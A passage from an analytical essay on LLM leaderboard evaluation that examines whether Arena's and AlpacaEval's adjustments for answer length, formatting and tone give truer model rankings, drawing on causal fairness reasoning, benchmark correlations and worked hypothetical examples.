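A third view is that neither the raw nor the adjusted score is the true one. Li and colleagues came close to this view when they introduced style control. They imagined one terse model that writes good code and accurate answers, and another that is less often correct but gives long, flowery answers with attractive formatting. They asked which was better and said the answer is "not one dimensional".

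The raw ranking compares answers as the models write them, while the adjusted ranking compares them at equal length and formatting. The flowery model could therefore lead the raw ranking and the terse model the adjusted one without either ranking being wrong. Which ranking to use depends on what someone wants to find out, just as the parent and the head teacher needed different estimates of a tutor's effect.

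Li and colleagues held this view inconsistently. They wanted people to "see both effects individually", but they also expected the adjusted score to be closer to a model's "intrinsic ability". That expectation assumes that organising an answer well and ending it at the right point are not abilities, although most editors would say they are.

### Choosing which features to control for

An adjusted score removes the effects of whichever features its designers choose to list. Arena's operators added emoji and tone to their list in 2025, in a version called sentiment control. Chen and colleagues counted the emoji in each answer and had Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash sort the chatbot's tone into five categories, from very negative to very positive. They gave Gemini the whole conversation and told it to ignore the user's messages and the mood of the topic. They ran the regression with and without controls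 for length and markdown.

| Feature | Coefficient with length and markdown | Coefficient without them |
|---|---|---|
| Very positive tone | 0.029 | 0.042 |
| Positive tone | 0.015 | 0.026 |
| Neutral tone | −0.026 | −0.046 |
| Negative tone | −0.043 | −0.052 |
| Very negative tone | −0.003 | 0.001 |
| Emoji count | −0.004 | −0.005 |

In direct contests, voters preferred a very positive answer to a neutral one 64% of the time and to a negative one 78% of the time. These percentages don't control for which models wrote the answers, so a tone may look popular partly because strong models use it. When the regression included all the features, Grok-3 and the experimental Llama 4 Maverick dropped in rank and Claude 3.7 rose.

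Surprisingly, very negative answers beat mildly negative ones 65% of the time and neutral ones 54% of the time. Chen and colleagues think this comes from requests such as "Roast me". An insulting answer to such a request does what the user asked, so its tone is part of its substance.

Other leaderboards have drawn up different lists. Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Technical Report* (2025) describes a ranking that controls for length, markdown and loading time. Its voters watched both answers appear as the models wrote them, and they tended to prefer the slower one. Scale AI suspects that people took the wait as a sign of deeper thought. The same votes produce quite different ranks depending on which features the regression includes:

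| Model | No control | Loading time only | Length only | Markdown only | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1 | 2 | 4 | 1 | 4 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 with extended thinking | 2 | 7 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 5 | 3 | 10 | 3 | 8 |
| o3 | 9 | 11 | 10 | 5 | 9 |

OpenAI's o3 ranks 11th without the markdown control and 5th with it. It gained from the control because its API version often returned plain text, which Scale AI showed to voters unchanged.

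Zilinskas, Farzana and Benavent (2026), in *What Wins a Vote?*, went further with about 137,000 votes from Compar:IA, an arena run by the French government. They adjusted for formatting alone, then for 13 features that also covered length, readability, sentence structure and vocabulary. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b fell 19 places under the formatting adjustment and 48 under the full one, while GPT-5.3 rose 18 places and then 43. (The full adjustment used slightly fewer votes.)

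Vocabulary variety, measured as the share of distinct words within a moving 50-word window, was one of the strongest features in the full regression. An answer one standard deviation more varied than its rival had 16.8% higher odds of winning, compared with 11.0% for bold text. Varied vocabulary may reflect good writing or the use of technical terms the question called for. Few readers would call either a distortion, but a regression can remove the advantage of varied vocabulary as easily as that of bold text.

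One way to decide which features to control for is to ask whether a sensible user could want each one. Nobody wants an answer because it appeared on the left of the screen, so Arena's correction for position is easy to justify. The case for controlling for loading time is nearly as clear, although the control only removes the bonus slow models get, and a user who cares about speed would want them to lose points. Refusal wording, which Li and colleagues named as a possible addition, is a harder case. Refusing a dangerous request may be right, but a control for words like "I can't" would treat that refusal the same as a needless one.

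The answer also depends on the task. When Zilinskas and colleagues sorted requests by type, one standard deviation more bold text was associated with 38.9% higher odds of winning for advice and 34.7% for summaries, but had no clear effect for translations. Code blocks were associated with 13.1% higher odds on coding requests and 6.1% lower odds on writing requests. These figures are only suggestive, because the sorting relied on unvalidated keywords and about a third of the requests fitted no category, but they are consistent with the guess that people like formatting where it is useful.

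A strict supporter of adjustment can object that this test is too generous, because a sensible user could want almost anything on some occasion. The objection is fair, but the evaluator must then decide how often users would have to want something for it to count as part of quality, and the votes don't provide that threshold.

### The parallel with pay gaps

People who study discrimination face the same decision. Suppose a company employs 100 men and 100 women. It pays every engineer $60,000 and every assistant $30,000, regardless of sex. Eighty of the men are engineers, but only twenty of the women are. Men therefore earn $54,000 on average and women $36,000, a gap of one third, which falls to zero when we adjust for occupation.

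Both figures are correct. The adjusted one shows that the company pays men and women equally for the same job, but not that it treats them fairly, because managers may have steered women away from engineering. If they did, the company discriminates through occupation, and adjusting for occupation hides the discrimination. Treating the adjusted gap as the measure of unfairness assumes that differences in occupation are a fair reason for unequal pay.

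*Avoiding Discrimination through Causal Reasoning* (Kilbertus, Rojas-Carulla and colleagues, 2017) formally defines such routes. A variable is "resolving" if gender or another protected attribute influences it "in a manner that we accept as non-discriminatory". The paper's example is admissions at Berkeley, which accepted a smaller share of women than of men. Women had applied more often to competitive departments, and after adjustment for department their acceptance rate was slightly higher than men's. Whether this clears the university of discrimination depends on whether choice of department is a resolving variable. Because the definition rests on what "we accept", someone has to make that judgement before calculating anything.

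Kilbertus and colleagues prove that even after someone has named the resolving variables, no test based only on observed data can determine in every case whether a predictor still discriminates by another route, because different causal structures can produce exactly the same data.

Some researchers judge whole causal paths instead of single variables. *State of the Art in Fair ML* (2018) summarises a method by Nabi and Shpitser that starts from a list of disallowed paths and calculates the effect along them. *The Causal Case Against Algorithmic Discrimination* (2022) gives an example in which an applicant's political beliefs affect hiring. A path through the applicant's address is unacceptable because an employer can't justify choosing people by where they live, but a path is acceptable if it includes at least one variable that justifies the decision.

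Under this rule, a longer answer to the light switch question can win because it warns about the breaker, but not because it merely looks thorough. Style control can't keep the first effect while removing the second, because it has only one coefficient for length.

Kilbertus and colleagues also distinguish two starting points. A sceptic treats every route from gender to the decision as a problem unless it passes through a resolving variable. A more benevolent observer allows every route except those through variables listed as suspect. Style control fits the benevolent view, because any feature it doesn't adjust for, such as tone or vocabulary, still counts in a model's favour. A medical benchmark that gives credit only for actions on an expert checklist fits the sceptical view.

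The comparison with gender and pay is imperfect. Any influence of gender on pay needs a defence because gender shouldn't affect pay, whereas an evaluation exists to detect the model's influence on the verdict. More of the burden therefore falls on whoever wants to remove part of that influence, though a supporter of length control can answer that developers can easily add words.

### Which score suits which purpose

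Someone choosing a chatbot will read its answers with their usual length and formatting. The raw score is closer to what that person needs, provided they resemble the voters. On Scale AI's platform, 88.6% of users had a college degree and the median age was 31.

Scale AI collects votes from people who have some use for the answers. It interrupts them in the middle of their own conversations and continues with whichever answer they pick. These voters still tended to prefer longer answers. An answer 2,000 tokens longer than its rival won 67% of the time, and one 2,000 tokens shorter won 20%. Those figures don't correct for which models wrote the answers, but they make it less convincing for a supporter of adjustment to say that Arena's voters like long answers because they judge a single comparison and move on.

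The style-controlled score is the better guide for a developer whose program needs answers in a fixed format. Suppose a shop's app displays answers to customers in a box that holds 60 words of plain text. Headings are useless there, and so is any lead a model gained from 600-word answers. But the score is still a rough guide, because it estimates how models compare when their answers are equally long, not when they are all very short. The best model at 500 words may not be the best at 60. The developer can use the style-controlled ranking to pick a few candidates and then test them with the app's own instructions.

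Researchers comparing two training methods usually want to know whether a method did more than make answers longer, since a prompt can ask for longer answers. A length-controlled win rate is useful for this. It is less useful when the method is meant to teach a model how much to write, because the adjustment then removes part of the improvement they want to measure. In that case, they would learn more from the raw win rate together with the average answer length.

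Arena already treats "which model is best?" as several questions, in effect. It chose the raw ranking as the default for Search, and in November 2025 it added eight leaderboards for occupational fields such as medicine and law. In June 2026 it launched a ranking of agents that uses votes along with signals such as file downloads and retries.

### Users who differ from the average voter

Raw and adjusted scores both average over voters, which matters if voters want different things. *Personalized Benchmarking* (Gârbacea, Wang and Tan, 2026) ranked models separately for each of 115 Chatbot Arena users who had cast at least 25 votes. It compared each user's ranking with the overall one by rank correlation, which is 1 when two rankings are identical and about 0 when they are unrelated.

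With the Bradley-Terry model, the average correlation was 0.04, and 57% of users had correlations below 0.1. With Elo, a method from chess that adjusts ratings a little after each contest, the average was 0.43. Gârbacea and colleagues conclude that a global leaderboard is "actively misleading" for choosing a model. They think Bradley-Terry is more sensitive to individual tastes than Elo.

Sparse data probably explains much of the difference. Users averaged 59 queries each, spread over 20 models, so the average user saw each model about six times. Someone with 25 votes saw each model two or three times. Without a penalty on extreme values, Bradley-Terry gives unlimited strength to a model that won both its contests, while Elo raises it by a few dozen points. With so few votes, two people with identical tastes could easily end up with very different personal rankings. The correlation of 0.04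 therefore doesn't measure how much people disagree, and even 0.43 probably exaggerates their disagreement.

Gârbacea and colleagues also predicted users' personal ratings from the topics and writing style of their queries. These predictions had 35% less error for Elo, and 12% less for Bradley-Terry, than using the average user's ratings. That suggests some differences in taste between users. But the test covered only 18 users, and the researchers chose their prediction models by how well they did on those same users, which makes the improvement look larger than it would be for new users.

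If tastes do differ, neither score fits everyone. In the earlier example of style control, model A led model B by 70 points in the raw ranking and by 27 after adjustment, because voters' preference for longer answers added 43 points to A's lead. A person who disliked length as much as the average voter liked it would subtract another 43 points, putting A 16 points behind. A leaderboard could let people choose how much length counts, and in which direction. Li and colleagues moved toward this in 2024 by publishing votes, style measurements and code so that others could experiment.

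### Publishing both scores

Zilinskas and colleagues recommend publishing raw and adjusted rankings side by side. The distance between them shows how much a model's position depends on presentation, though not which position is more accurate. They also say that an adjustment for length and markdown "should be described as a choice". On Compar:IA's own leaderboard, which controls for style by default, they recorded these ranks on 27 July 2026:

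| Model | Raw rank | Rank with style control |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3 | 47 | 1 |
| Mistral Medium (August 2025 version) | 2 | 28 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 4 | 4 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 5 | 12 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 15 | 27 |

One objection is that developers will quote whichever score is better. OpenAI could truthfully have advertised first place that day, and Mistral second place. Something similar was possible in early 2025, when a copy of the Chatbot Arena leaderboard on Hugging Face listed a preview of Grok-3 first in the raw ranking and third with style control.

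When Meta launched Llama 4, it cited the experimental model's raw score but not its lower style-controlled rank. This is the nearest documented case of selective quotation, but the evidence is weak because the raw ranking was apparently still the default at the time. In the statement Willison quoted, Arena's operators complained about how Meta had presented the model, not about which score it cited.

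Developers can already choose among dozens of benchmarks, so hiding one of the scores wouldn't stop them from being selective. The private testing that Arena's critics described also gives them far more to choose from than two columns of scores. LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* disputes some of the critics' figures, including the share of open models on the leaderboard, which it puts at 40.9% rather than the critics' 8.8%. Showing both scores on the same page lets a journalist or competitor quickly check a developer's claim about its model's score.

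The objection is stronger against publishing many adjusted scores. Style control's four features allow 15 adjusted rankings, and the 13 features in the French study allow 8,191. A developer could probably find a flattering one for almost any model. Zilinskas and colleagues therefore want the adjustments "prespecified", meaning the operators fix the list of features before seeing how the ranking changes.

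Operators who publish both scores must still decide which one visitors see first. Many people will never open the second ranking, so they will see only the default. The operators can add a sentence beside it saying what it estimates and for whom.

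## What the adjusted scores have been checked against

AlpacaEval and Arena need different evidence for their adjustments because AlpacaEval's judge is a language model and Arena's judges are people. Suppose 100 people compare the two answers about the light switch and 60 prefer the longer one. If a model judge is meant to predict people's choices and gives the longer answer an 80% chance of being better, its estimate is 20 points too high. The votes are then enough to show that a correction that brings the estimate closer to 60% is an improvement.

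Style control might turn those 60 votes into an estimate of 52. Collecting more votes can't show that 52 is right, because about 60% of the new voters would pick the longer answer too. Anyone who prefers the lower figure is overruling the voters and has to justify that with something other than votes.

Zilinskas and colleagues found that a regression predicted the French votes slightly better when it included more style features. It picked the right winner in 63.5% of contests when it included formatting, and in 64.2% when it also included length and language. This confirms that such features go along with winning, but defenders of the raw ranking already accept that. They deny that voters are mistaken to favor these features, and predicting votes better doesn't settle that question.

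### AlpacaEval's match with Arena

Dubois and colleagues checked their correction against human votes by comparing AlpacaEval's ranking with Chatbot Arena's for the 38 models on both. They used Spearman's rank correlation:

ρ = 1 − 6Σd² / (n(n² − 1))

The correlation between the models' two rankings was 0.94 for raw win rates and 0.98 for length-controlled ones. With 38 models, 0.94 means that a model's two ranks typically differ by about 3.8 places (the root mean square difference), and 0.98 means that they differ by about 2.2.

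The improvement has a bootstrap p-value of 0.07, calculated from random resamples of the data. If length control made no difference, a gap this large would appear about 7% of the time, so the result just misses the usual 5% threshold. The two other corrections also raised the correlation, to 0.96 for the length-normalised win rate and 0.95 for the length-balanced one. It is mildly reassuring that three different formulas raised the correlation, although all three used the same models and votes.

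The most likely explanation is that length influenced the model judge more than it influenced Arena's voters. Suppose a wordy model gains 25 points of win rate from its length with the model judge and 10 points with voters. Its raw score then overestimates its win rate with voters by 15 points. Removing the whole effect of length underestimates it by only 10. In this simple case, removing the whole effect reduces the error whenever length influences voters less than half as much as it influences the judge. The rise to 0.98 is therefore compatible with voters favoring longer answers.

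Dubois and colleagues used Arena ratings that had not been adjusted for style, because Arena introduced style control months later. Those ratings still included whatever preference people had for length.

If the aim is to match people, the better correction for the wordy model is 15 points, not 25. Maia Polo, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging Human and LLM Judgments*, propose a method that works this way. They assume that each answer, or pair of answers, has an underlying human score, and that the model judge's score departs from it in a regular way:

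judge's score = β × human score + γ × features

The features can include length, formatting or tone, and γ measures how far each one shifts the judge's scores away from people's. A small set of human labels is enough to estimate β and γ, which then turn the judge's other scores into predictions of human ones. In tests with six model judges, including on Chatbot Arena votes, this method brought the judges' verdicts closer to people's. It requires human labels, whereas AlpacaEval's regression requires only the judge's verdicts. Maia Polo and colleagues warn that removing a feature that both people and the judge value can widen the gap between their scores. This seems to have happened with Hu and colleagues' human votes, which raw win rates matched better than length-controlled win rates did.

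### A later check with newer models

Liu, Liu and Cohan (2025), in *On Evaluating LLM Alignment by Evaluating LLMs as Judges*, repeated the comparison with 23 models and Arena rankings from April 2025. By then Arena also published a style-controlled ranking, so they could compare each benchmark with both rankings. They also included Arena-Hard, the predecessor of Arena-Hard-v2.

| Benchmark score | Correlation with raw Arena ranking | Correlation with style-controlled Arena ranking |
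|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval, raw | 0.839 | 0.761 |
| AlpacaEval, length-controlled | 0.815 | 0.746 |
| Arena-Hard, raw | 0.936 | 0.905 |
| Arena-Hard, style-controlled | 0.857 | 0.882 |

The raw version of each benchmark matched Arena better than the adjusted version, even when Arena's ranking was style-controlled. Length control moved Claude 3.5 Sonnet from 13th to 10th of the 23 models, closer to its 4th place on style-controlled Arena. But it moved Llama 3.1 405B from 11th to 13th, further from its 5th place there.

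The two AlpacaEval correlations are too close to distinguish with only 23 models. Their order also reverses when Liu and colleagues average each model's AlpacaEval rank with its rank on IFEval, which uses a program to check whether answers follow explicit instructions. The averaged rank correlates with style-controlled Arena at 0.925 using length-controlled win rates and 0.891 using raw ones. These results aren't good evidence that length control hurts, but the advantage it had in 2024 doesn't clearly carry over to newer models. All the benchmarks matched Arena less well than their developers first reported. Liu and colleagues think this is because stronger models are harder to tell apart.

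By contrast, *Decentralized Arena* (2025) found that adjusting its own automatic ranking for length, headers, lists and bold text together brought it closer to the style-controlled Arena ranking on every dimension compared. Adjusting for only one of these features could bring the two rankings closer on one dimension and move them further apart on another.

### Rankings and single answers

A close match between rankings doesn't mean that the judge and the voters agree about particular answers. Liu and colleagues had GPT-4o judge every pair of answers twice, swapping the order the second time. The two verdicts conflicted on 50.7% of comparisons using Arena-Hard's instructions and 58.3% of those using AlpacaEval's. Yet GPT-4o's ranking of the 23 models on Arena-Hard correlated with Arena's at 0.911. When the judge picks the answer shown first both times, each model gets one win and neither gains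 an advantage, so the consistent verdicts decide the ranking.

Errors about length can cancel in the same way. Suppose half of a model's long answers contain safety steps like those in the light-switch answer, and half contain padding. Length control deducts too much from the useful answers and too little from the padded ones, but the model's average can still come out right. That may be good enough for a leaderboard. A developer choosing good answers to train on would need a check on individual answers, which the 0.98 correlation doesn't provide.

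### Standards other than the vote

An obvious outside standard for Arena is whether the answer worked. Someone who asked about a light switch, for example, could report whether it now works safely. But Arena's voters choose before trying the advice, and none of the studies below followed people long enough to learn whether it worked.

Experts have also reviewed users' votes. Miroyan and colleagues had three experts judge 100 contests from Arena's search section, and the experts agreed with the users 68% of the time when ties were left out, compared with the 50% expected from guessing. *SciArena* (2025) describes a site where researchers vote on answers to questions about scientific literature. Three of the paper's authors reviewed 133 votes and called 73.7% clearly reasonable, 17.3% debatable and 9.0% incorrect.

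These reviews suggest that voters make some mistakes, though a disagreement can also be a difference in taste. Miroyan and colleagues say they don't treat the preferred answer as the objectively correct one. For style control, the share of mistaken votes matters less than whether they favor one style. If voters wrongly pick a short answer as often as they wrongly pick a long one, subtracting an effect of length won't fix either error. A useful review would report separately how often experts overturned votes for the longer answer and for the shorter one.

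Correct answers are the easiest standard to apply because many benchmarks already have them, but they cover only some of what people ask. *What Do People Actually Want From AI?* (2026) checked a sample of 50 and found factual claims in only 12 responses, nine of which contained at least one error. Most of the conversations were about recommendations, feelings, or general political and moral questions. In two cases the user picked the option with the most mistakes. Another user, an expert on Italian comics, kept testing the model until it made something up.

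### SOS-Bench

In *Style Outweighs Substance*, Feuer, Goldblum and colleagues (2024) compared model judges' preferences with benchmarks that have known answers. They combined 19 existing tests of world knowledge, instruction following and safety into SOS-Bench, and concluded that the judges' preferences don't correlate with scores on these tests.

Some of the evidence comes from Feuer and colleagues, who examined how direct preference optimisation changed small Llama 3 models already trained on example answers.

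| Training examples | World knowledge | Instruction following | Safety | Arena-Hard (model judge) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tulu | 25.5 → 24.5 | 43.8 → 44.5 | 50.6 → 51.0 | 4.3 → 12.4 |
| Magpie | 23.6 → 21.8 | 36.6 → 38.5 | 43.9 → 48.9 | 18.0 → 40.8 |
| UltraChat | 23.2 → 21.4 | 41.4 → 39.4 | 47.9 → 48.5 | 9.2 → 13.8 |

The Magpie model's score from the judge more than doubled while its knowledge score fell. Its safety score rose by five points, so the judge wasn't rewarding only style. Still, a reader who saw only the last column would badly overestimate how much the model had improved.

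Feuer and colleagues also altered the Magpie model's answers and had GPT-4o-mini judge them again. Changing one important fact in each answer, for instance by replacing "always" with "never", lowered the score by 13%. Compressing the answers as far as possible, with instructions to keep every factual claim, lowered it by 63%. Rewriting them in a sarcastic tone lowered it by 96%.

In another test, judges rated answers on five criteria as well as overall. Across four judges, the average correlation with a model's overall rating was 0.999 for style, 0.881 for correctness and 0.114 for conciseness. The style correlation is so high that the judges may have given good style marks to whichever answers they liked.

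This evidence is a good reason to distrust a model judge that penalizes a false statement less than a short answer. It supports length control less strongly, because length control removes the reward for length without adding a penalty for errors. Feuer and colleagues used Arena-Hard's standard scores and didn't test whether adjusted scores would have matched the benchmarks better. They also warn that other model-judged benchmarks may behave differently.

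In a comparison of eight leading models, Chatbot Arena's ratings, which come from human votes, correlated at 0.68 with HELM and 0.65 with LiveBench, two collections of questions with known answers. Arena-Hard's scores correlated somewhat less, at 0.40 and 0.51. With only eight models, a correlation has to reach about 0.71 before chance becomes an unlikely explanation, so none of these four figures is firm.

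### RSI Arena

One direct way to test style control is to check whether adjusted human ratings match outside measures better than raw ones do. *RSI Arena* (Huang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports one such comparison from October 2026. Ten leading AI models each spent up to six days training the same NVIDIA base model into an assistant. People at a conference and online then compared the ten assistants without knowing which was which, and 795 of their votes went into the ratings.

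Huang and colleagues measured each new assistant's ability by how much of the gap between the base model and NVIDIA's own finished assistant it had closed, taking the median over 12 benchmarks. The rank correlation between this measure and the human ratings was 0.73 without style control and 0.72 with it, which is the smallest difference possible with ten models. A study this small would probably have missed a modest benefit or harm from style control.

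The gap between the highest and lowest ratings among the ten models shrank from 365 points to 208, and NVIDIA's own assistant lost its 21-point lead over the best of the ten. But models that wrote longer answers still tended to rate higher, and the correlation between a model's median answer length and its rating fell only from 0.78 to 0.72. Some of the short answers may really have been worse, since more than a fifth of the lowest-rated model's answers had fewer than 150 characters.

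The correlation depended far more on the benchmark than on whether the ratings were raw or adjusted. Scores on WildBench, a set of realistic chat requests, correlated with the raw ratings at 0.95, while scores on one of the two competition-maths tests correlated at 0.10. However, WildBench uses a model judge, which may favour fuller answers as the voters do.

In a second round, the AI models received the votes on their assistants and had three more days to improve them. The style coefficients from the two rounds look quite different from each other and from Arena's:

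| Feature | First round | Second round | Arena, August 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length | 0.17 | 0.39 | 0.25 |
| Lists | 0.29 | 0.22 | 0.03 |
| Bold text | 0.22 | −0.01 | 0.02 |
| Headers | −0.01 | 0.12 | 0.02 |

In the first round, lists and bold text seemed to matter more than length, but the 95% interval for length ran from −0.04 to 0.37. A few hundred votes are too few to show which feature matters most. The models and questions had also changed between rounds.

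Eight of the ten assistants closed some of their style-controlled gap to NVIDIA's assistant in the second round. These gains were not clearly related to changes on the benchmarks (correlation of −0.19). The assistant that gained most was trained by DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, and its median answer had grown from 61 tokens to 508. Its gap shrank from 207 points to 35, even though style control was meant to remove the benefit of length. Either its fuller answers were better, or the adjustment missed part of that benefit.

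### Raw and adjusted French ratings against benchmarks

Zilinskas and colleagues ran the broadest test, comparing Compar:IA's rankings with seven benchmarks that don't use arena votes. They calculated three rankings from the same 127,092 votes: a raw ranking, one adjusted for formatting but not length, and one adjusted for all 13 features, including length and vocabulary.

| Benchmark | Models | Raw | Formatting control | Full control |
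|---|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch Capabilities Index (many benchmarks combined) | 38 | 0.717 | 0.703 | 0.635 |
| GPQA Diamond (science) | 32 | 0.753 | 0.741 | 0.664 |
| LiveBench (mixed questions) | 17 | 0.419 | 0.277 | 0.358 |
| FrontierMath (advanced maths) | 13 | 0.699 | 0.655 | 0.534 |
| SciCode (scientific programming) | 12 | 0.413 | 0.399 | 0.336 |
| ARC-AGI-2 (abstract puzzles) | 10 | 0.537 | 0.488 | 0.303 |
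| Aider Polyglot (code editing) | 10 | 0.382 | 0.345 | 0.539 |

Controlling for formatting lowered the correlation with all seven benchmarks, and full control lowered it with six. None of these differences is statistically clear. For the Epoch index, the 95% interval for the effect of formatting control runs from −0.079 to +0.054. The agreement across the seven benchmarks is also weaker evidence than seven independent results would be, because the benchmarks test overlapping sets of models on related abilities.

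Both adjustments differ from Arena's, which covers length and markdown but not vocabulary or sentence structure. The comparison with the Epoch index also leaves out some of the models that style control moves most, including GPT-5.3, which style control lifted to the top of Compar:IA's public leaderboard.

That rise alone is weak support for style control, because it matches what many people would already expect of GPT-5.3. LMSYS appealed to similar expectations about GPT-4o-mini and Claude when it introduced style control. Zilinskas and colleagues call this "face-validity evidence" and point out that the expectation comes from earlier evaluations and prior beliefs. The adjusted leaderboard also had odd results, such as Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite ranking above the larger Gemini 3.1 Pro.

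They also compared their rankings with four Arena rankings. Controlling for formatting slightly raised the correlation with all four, though again by less than the uncertainty. But Arena's rankings also come from votes, so a closer match with them can't justify overriding voters' preferences.

Even a clear result on the benchmarks would need careful interpretation. If better models use more formatting, controlling for formatting can lower the match with benchmarks without removing anything that readers value. For example, suppose the models that know the most also use the most bold text, and the bold text helps nobody. Voters who like bold text would push those models up, and the raw ranking would match a knowledge test better because of it. In the French data, models that used more formatting did tend to have higher raw ratings (a correlation of 0.60). That could be because formatting wins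 votes, because better models format more, or both.

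## Whether regression can separate length from what the extra words say

The length terms in AlpacaEval's and Arena's regressions have the same problem as formatting in the French data. Longer answers often contain more content, and neither regression measures that content.

### What "mediator" and "confounder" imply

Dubois and colleagues mostly describe length as an undesirable mediator, while Li and colleagues call it a confounder, so the two groups have to defend different claims.

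Anyone who calls length a mediator has to defend the value judgement that its effect shouldn't count and the factual claim that nothing left out of the regression influences both an answer's length and its chance of winning. A safety warning, for example, could add 30 words and also win votes. The length coefficient would then include the warning's effect, and the adjusted score would no longer estimate a controlled direct effect.

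Calling length a confounder is a stronger claim. It implies that removing the effect of length takes away nothing that the model earned.

Length can't be a confounder when the cause being studied is the model, but it could be if the cause is the answer's substance. Length might accompany substance for unrelated reasons, such as one company's preference for long answers. But if having more to say makes an answer longer, length is partly a result of substance, and removing its effect also removes some of the credit for substance. Li and colleagues acknowledge that this may happen, describing their analysis as "still observational" and mentioning a possible correlation between length and substantive quality.

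*Evaluating LLM Uncertainty in Long-Form Generation Using Deterministic Ground Truth* (2026) describes a similar result more cautiously, as an adjusted association between length and responses, "not a causal length effect", because the researchers hadn't randomised length. The same caution applies to Arena's style coefficients, especially because, according to Huang and colleagues, the style-controlled ranking has been the leaderboard's default view since May 2025.

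### Two worlds with the same votes

Suppose a model and a baseline answer 800 requests. On 400 of them the two answers are equally long, and the model wins 200. On the other 400 the model's answer is twice as long, and it wins 300. Its raw win rate is 500 out of 800, or 62.5%.

These results could come from a "padding world", where the extra words repeat the question and offer further help, and judges like length itself. They could also come from a "caveat world", where the extra words are a warning the reader needs, such as "turn off the power before touching a light switch". These judges ignore length but pick the answer with the warning 75% of the time.

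The regression uses only the wins and the lengths, which are identical in the two worlds. When the answers are equally long, the model has an even chance of winning, so its own term is 0. When its answer is longer, its odds are three to one, so the length term adds 1.10 to the log-odds. Setting the length term to zero gives an adjusted win rate of 50% in either world.

| | Padding world | Caveat world |
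|---|---|---|
| Wins when the answers are equally long | 200 of 400 | 200 of 400 |
| Wins when the model's answer is longer | 300 of 400 | 300 of 400 |
| Raw win rate | 62.5% | 62.5% |
| Length-controlled win rate | 50% | 50% |
| Win rate if the model matched the baseline's length but kept everything useful | 50% | 62.5% |

In the padding world, the adjusted score is right, because the model is no better than the baseline. In the caveat world, the model gave a more helpful answer to half the requests, and the adjustment removes all the credit for it. More votes wouldn't help tell the two worlds apart, because they would follow the same pattern in both. The example is hypothetical and appears in neither Dubois and colleagues' paper nor Li and colleagues' post. It follows from both of their formulas, though AlpacaEval's penalty on large length coefficients would change the result slightly.

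Voters probably respond to both length itself and what the extra words say, and some data sets make it almost impossible to separate the two. In *JudgmentBench* (2026), people compared pairs of model outputs that the researchers had generated to differ in quality. The better output was also the longer one in 99.3% of comparisons, and people preferred the better one 66.9% of the time. They could have been responding to quality, to length or to both. The researchers found no evidence that a larger gap in length made people more likely to choose the better output. This is slight evidence against a simple preference for longer answers, but that preference could also level off once one answer is clearly longer.

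### Where the length coefficient comes from

Both regressions give each model its own term, which limits what they can show about the effect of length. Suppose model A's answers are always one unit longer than model B's, and A wins 60% of the votes, which is a log-odds of 0.41. The regression has to divide that 0.41 between A's lead in strength and the effect of length. If length has no effect, A leads by 70 points on Arena's scale. If one unit of length adds 0.41, the two models are equally strong, and if it adds 0.82, A is 70 points behind. All three fit the votes equally well.

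Yan (2025), in *Inference in a generalized Bradley-Terry model for paired comparisons with covariates*, gives the general rule for regressions of the same form as style control, with one strength per competitor and extra features for each contest. If a feature is just the difference between the two competitors' fixed attributes, the data can't determine its coefficient, however many contests there are.

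Applied to language models, the rule means that the length coefficient depends on how the length gap varies from one request to the next. AlpacaEval fits each model separately against a single baseline, so no other information is available. Arena's formula provides a little more. For three models that always wrote 500, 250 and 125 tokens, the length fraction would be 0.33 between neighbours but 0.60 between the longest and the shortest, not the 0.67 obtained by adding the two neighbouring fractions. That small difference would allow an estimate, but a poor one, because it would depend on the formula having exactly the right curve.

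Both methods then apply the coefficient to lasting differences between models. This assumes that a model benefits from always writing more than its rivals in the same way as it benefits from writing more than usual on one request. But a model might write more than usual on one request because it knows the subject well, and more than its rivals on every request because its developer trained it to be chatty.

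Suppose that when models write one unit more than usual, their log-odds of winning rise by 0.4, of which 0.3 comes from better content and 0.1 from length itself. Another model writes one unit more than its rivals on every prompt, and the extra text is all padding. The padding raises its log-odds by 0.1, or 17 rating points, but style control deducts 0.4, or 69 points.

Regression can also correct too little for length. Models may write more when they have trouble with a task, as *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation* suggested, and those longer answers would tend to lose. This would lower the length coefficient, so a habitually wordy model would keep most of what it gained from padding.

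### Refusals and worked reasoning

Refusals are usually short and usually lose to real answers. Voters reject them for reasons other than length, but the regression partly attributes their losses to length.

Suppose a model refuses 100 of 1,000 requests and wins 5 of those comparisons. On the other 900, its answers are as long as the baseline's and it wins 450. Its raw win rate is 45.5%. An AlpacaEval-style regression without a penalty would attribute the losses on refusals to their length and give the model an adjusted score of 50%. The model would then rank above a rival that never refuses and wins 48% at equal length, even though the rival has the higher raw win rate.

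Refusals leave the same pattern in the data as deliberately shortened answers, so AlpacaEval's penalty should restore some of the loss a model should take for refusing. How much is unclear, because Dubois and colleagues didn't test the penalty on refusals.

Arena's shared coefficient offsets less of the penalty for a short refusal. A refusal of 20 tokens against an answer of 380 has a length fraction of −0.9. If the standard deviation of that fraction were 0.33, the published coefficient of 0.249 would attribute a drop of about 0.68 in the log-odds of winning to brevity. A refusal that loses 95% of the time has log-odds of −2.94, so most of the loss would still count against the model. Refusals also raise the shared coefficient slightly, which lowers the scores of wordy models, even those that never refuse.

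If Nathan Lambert was right about Claude 3.5 Sonnet's refusals, the model may have risen under style control partly because it got credit for refusals that voters had good reason to reject. Li and colleagues don't report a ranking that excludes refusals.

Worked reasoning has a similar effect among longer answers. Suppose someone asks what an $80 jacket costs after a 25% discount and then 10% tax. One model subtracts 15% and answers "$68". Another writes that the discount brings the price to $60 and the tax brings it to $66. The steps make the second answer longer, more likely to be right and easier to check. If voters pick it because $66 is correct, the regression attributes part of that preference to length.

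Li and colleagues name this kind of explanation as a possible hidden cause that raises both length and quality. Many newer models reason in text that voters don't see, so for those models the problem now concerns only the steps shown in the answer.

Adding a feature for refusals would make the length coefficient more accurate, because it would separate the effect of refusing from the effect of being brief. But style control removes the effect of every feature in its list, so models would also no longer lose points for refusing. To avoid this, Arena could include refusals when estimating the length coefficient, then add their effect back to the models' scores. The same approach would work for correctness or worked reasoning if someone measured them.

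### When a length adjustment reversed the result

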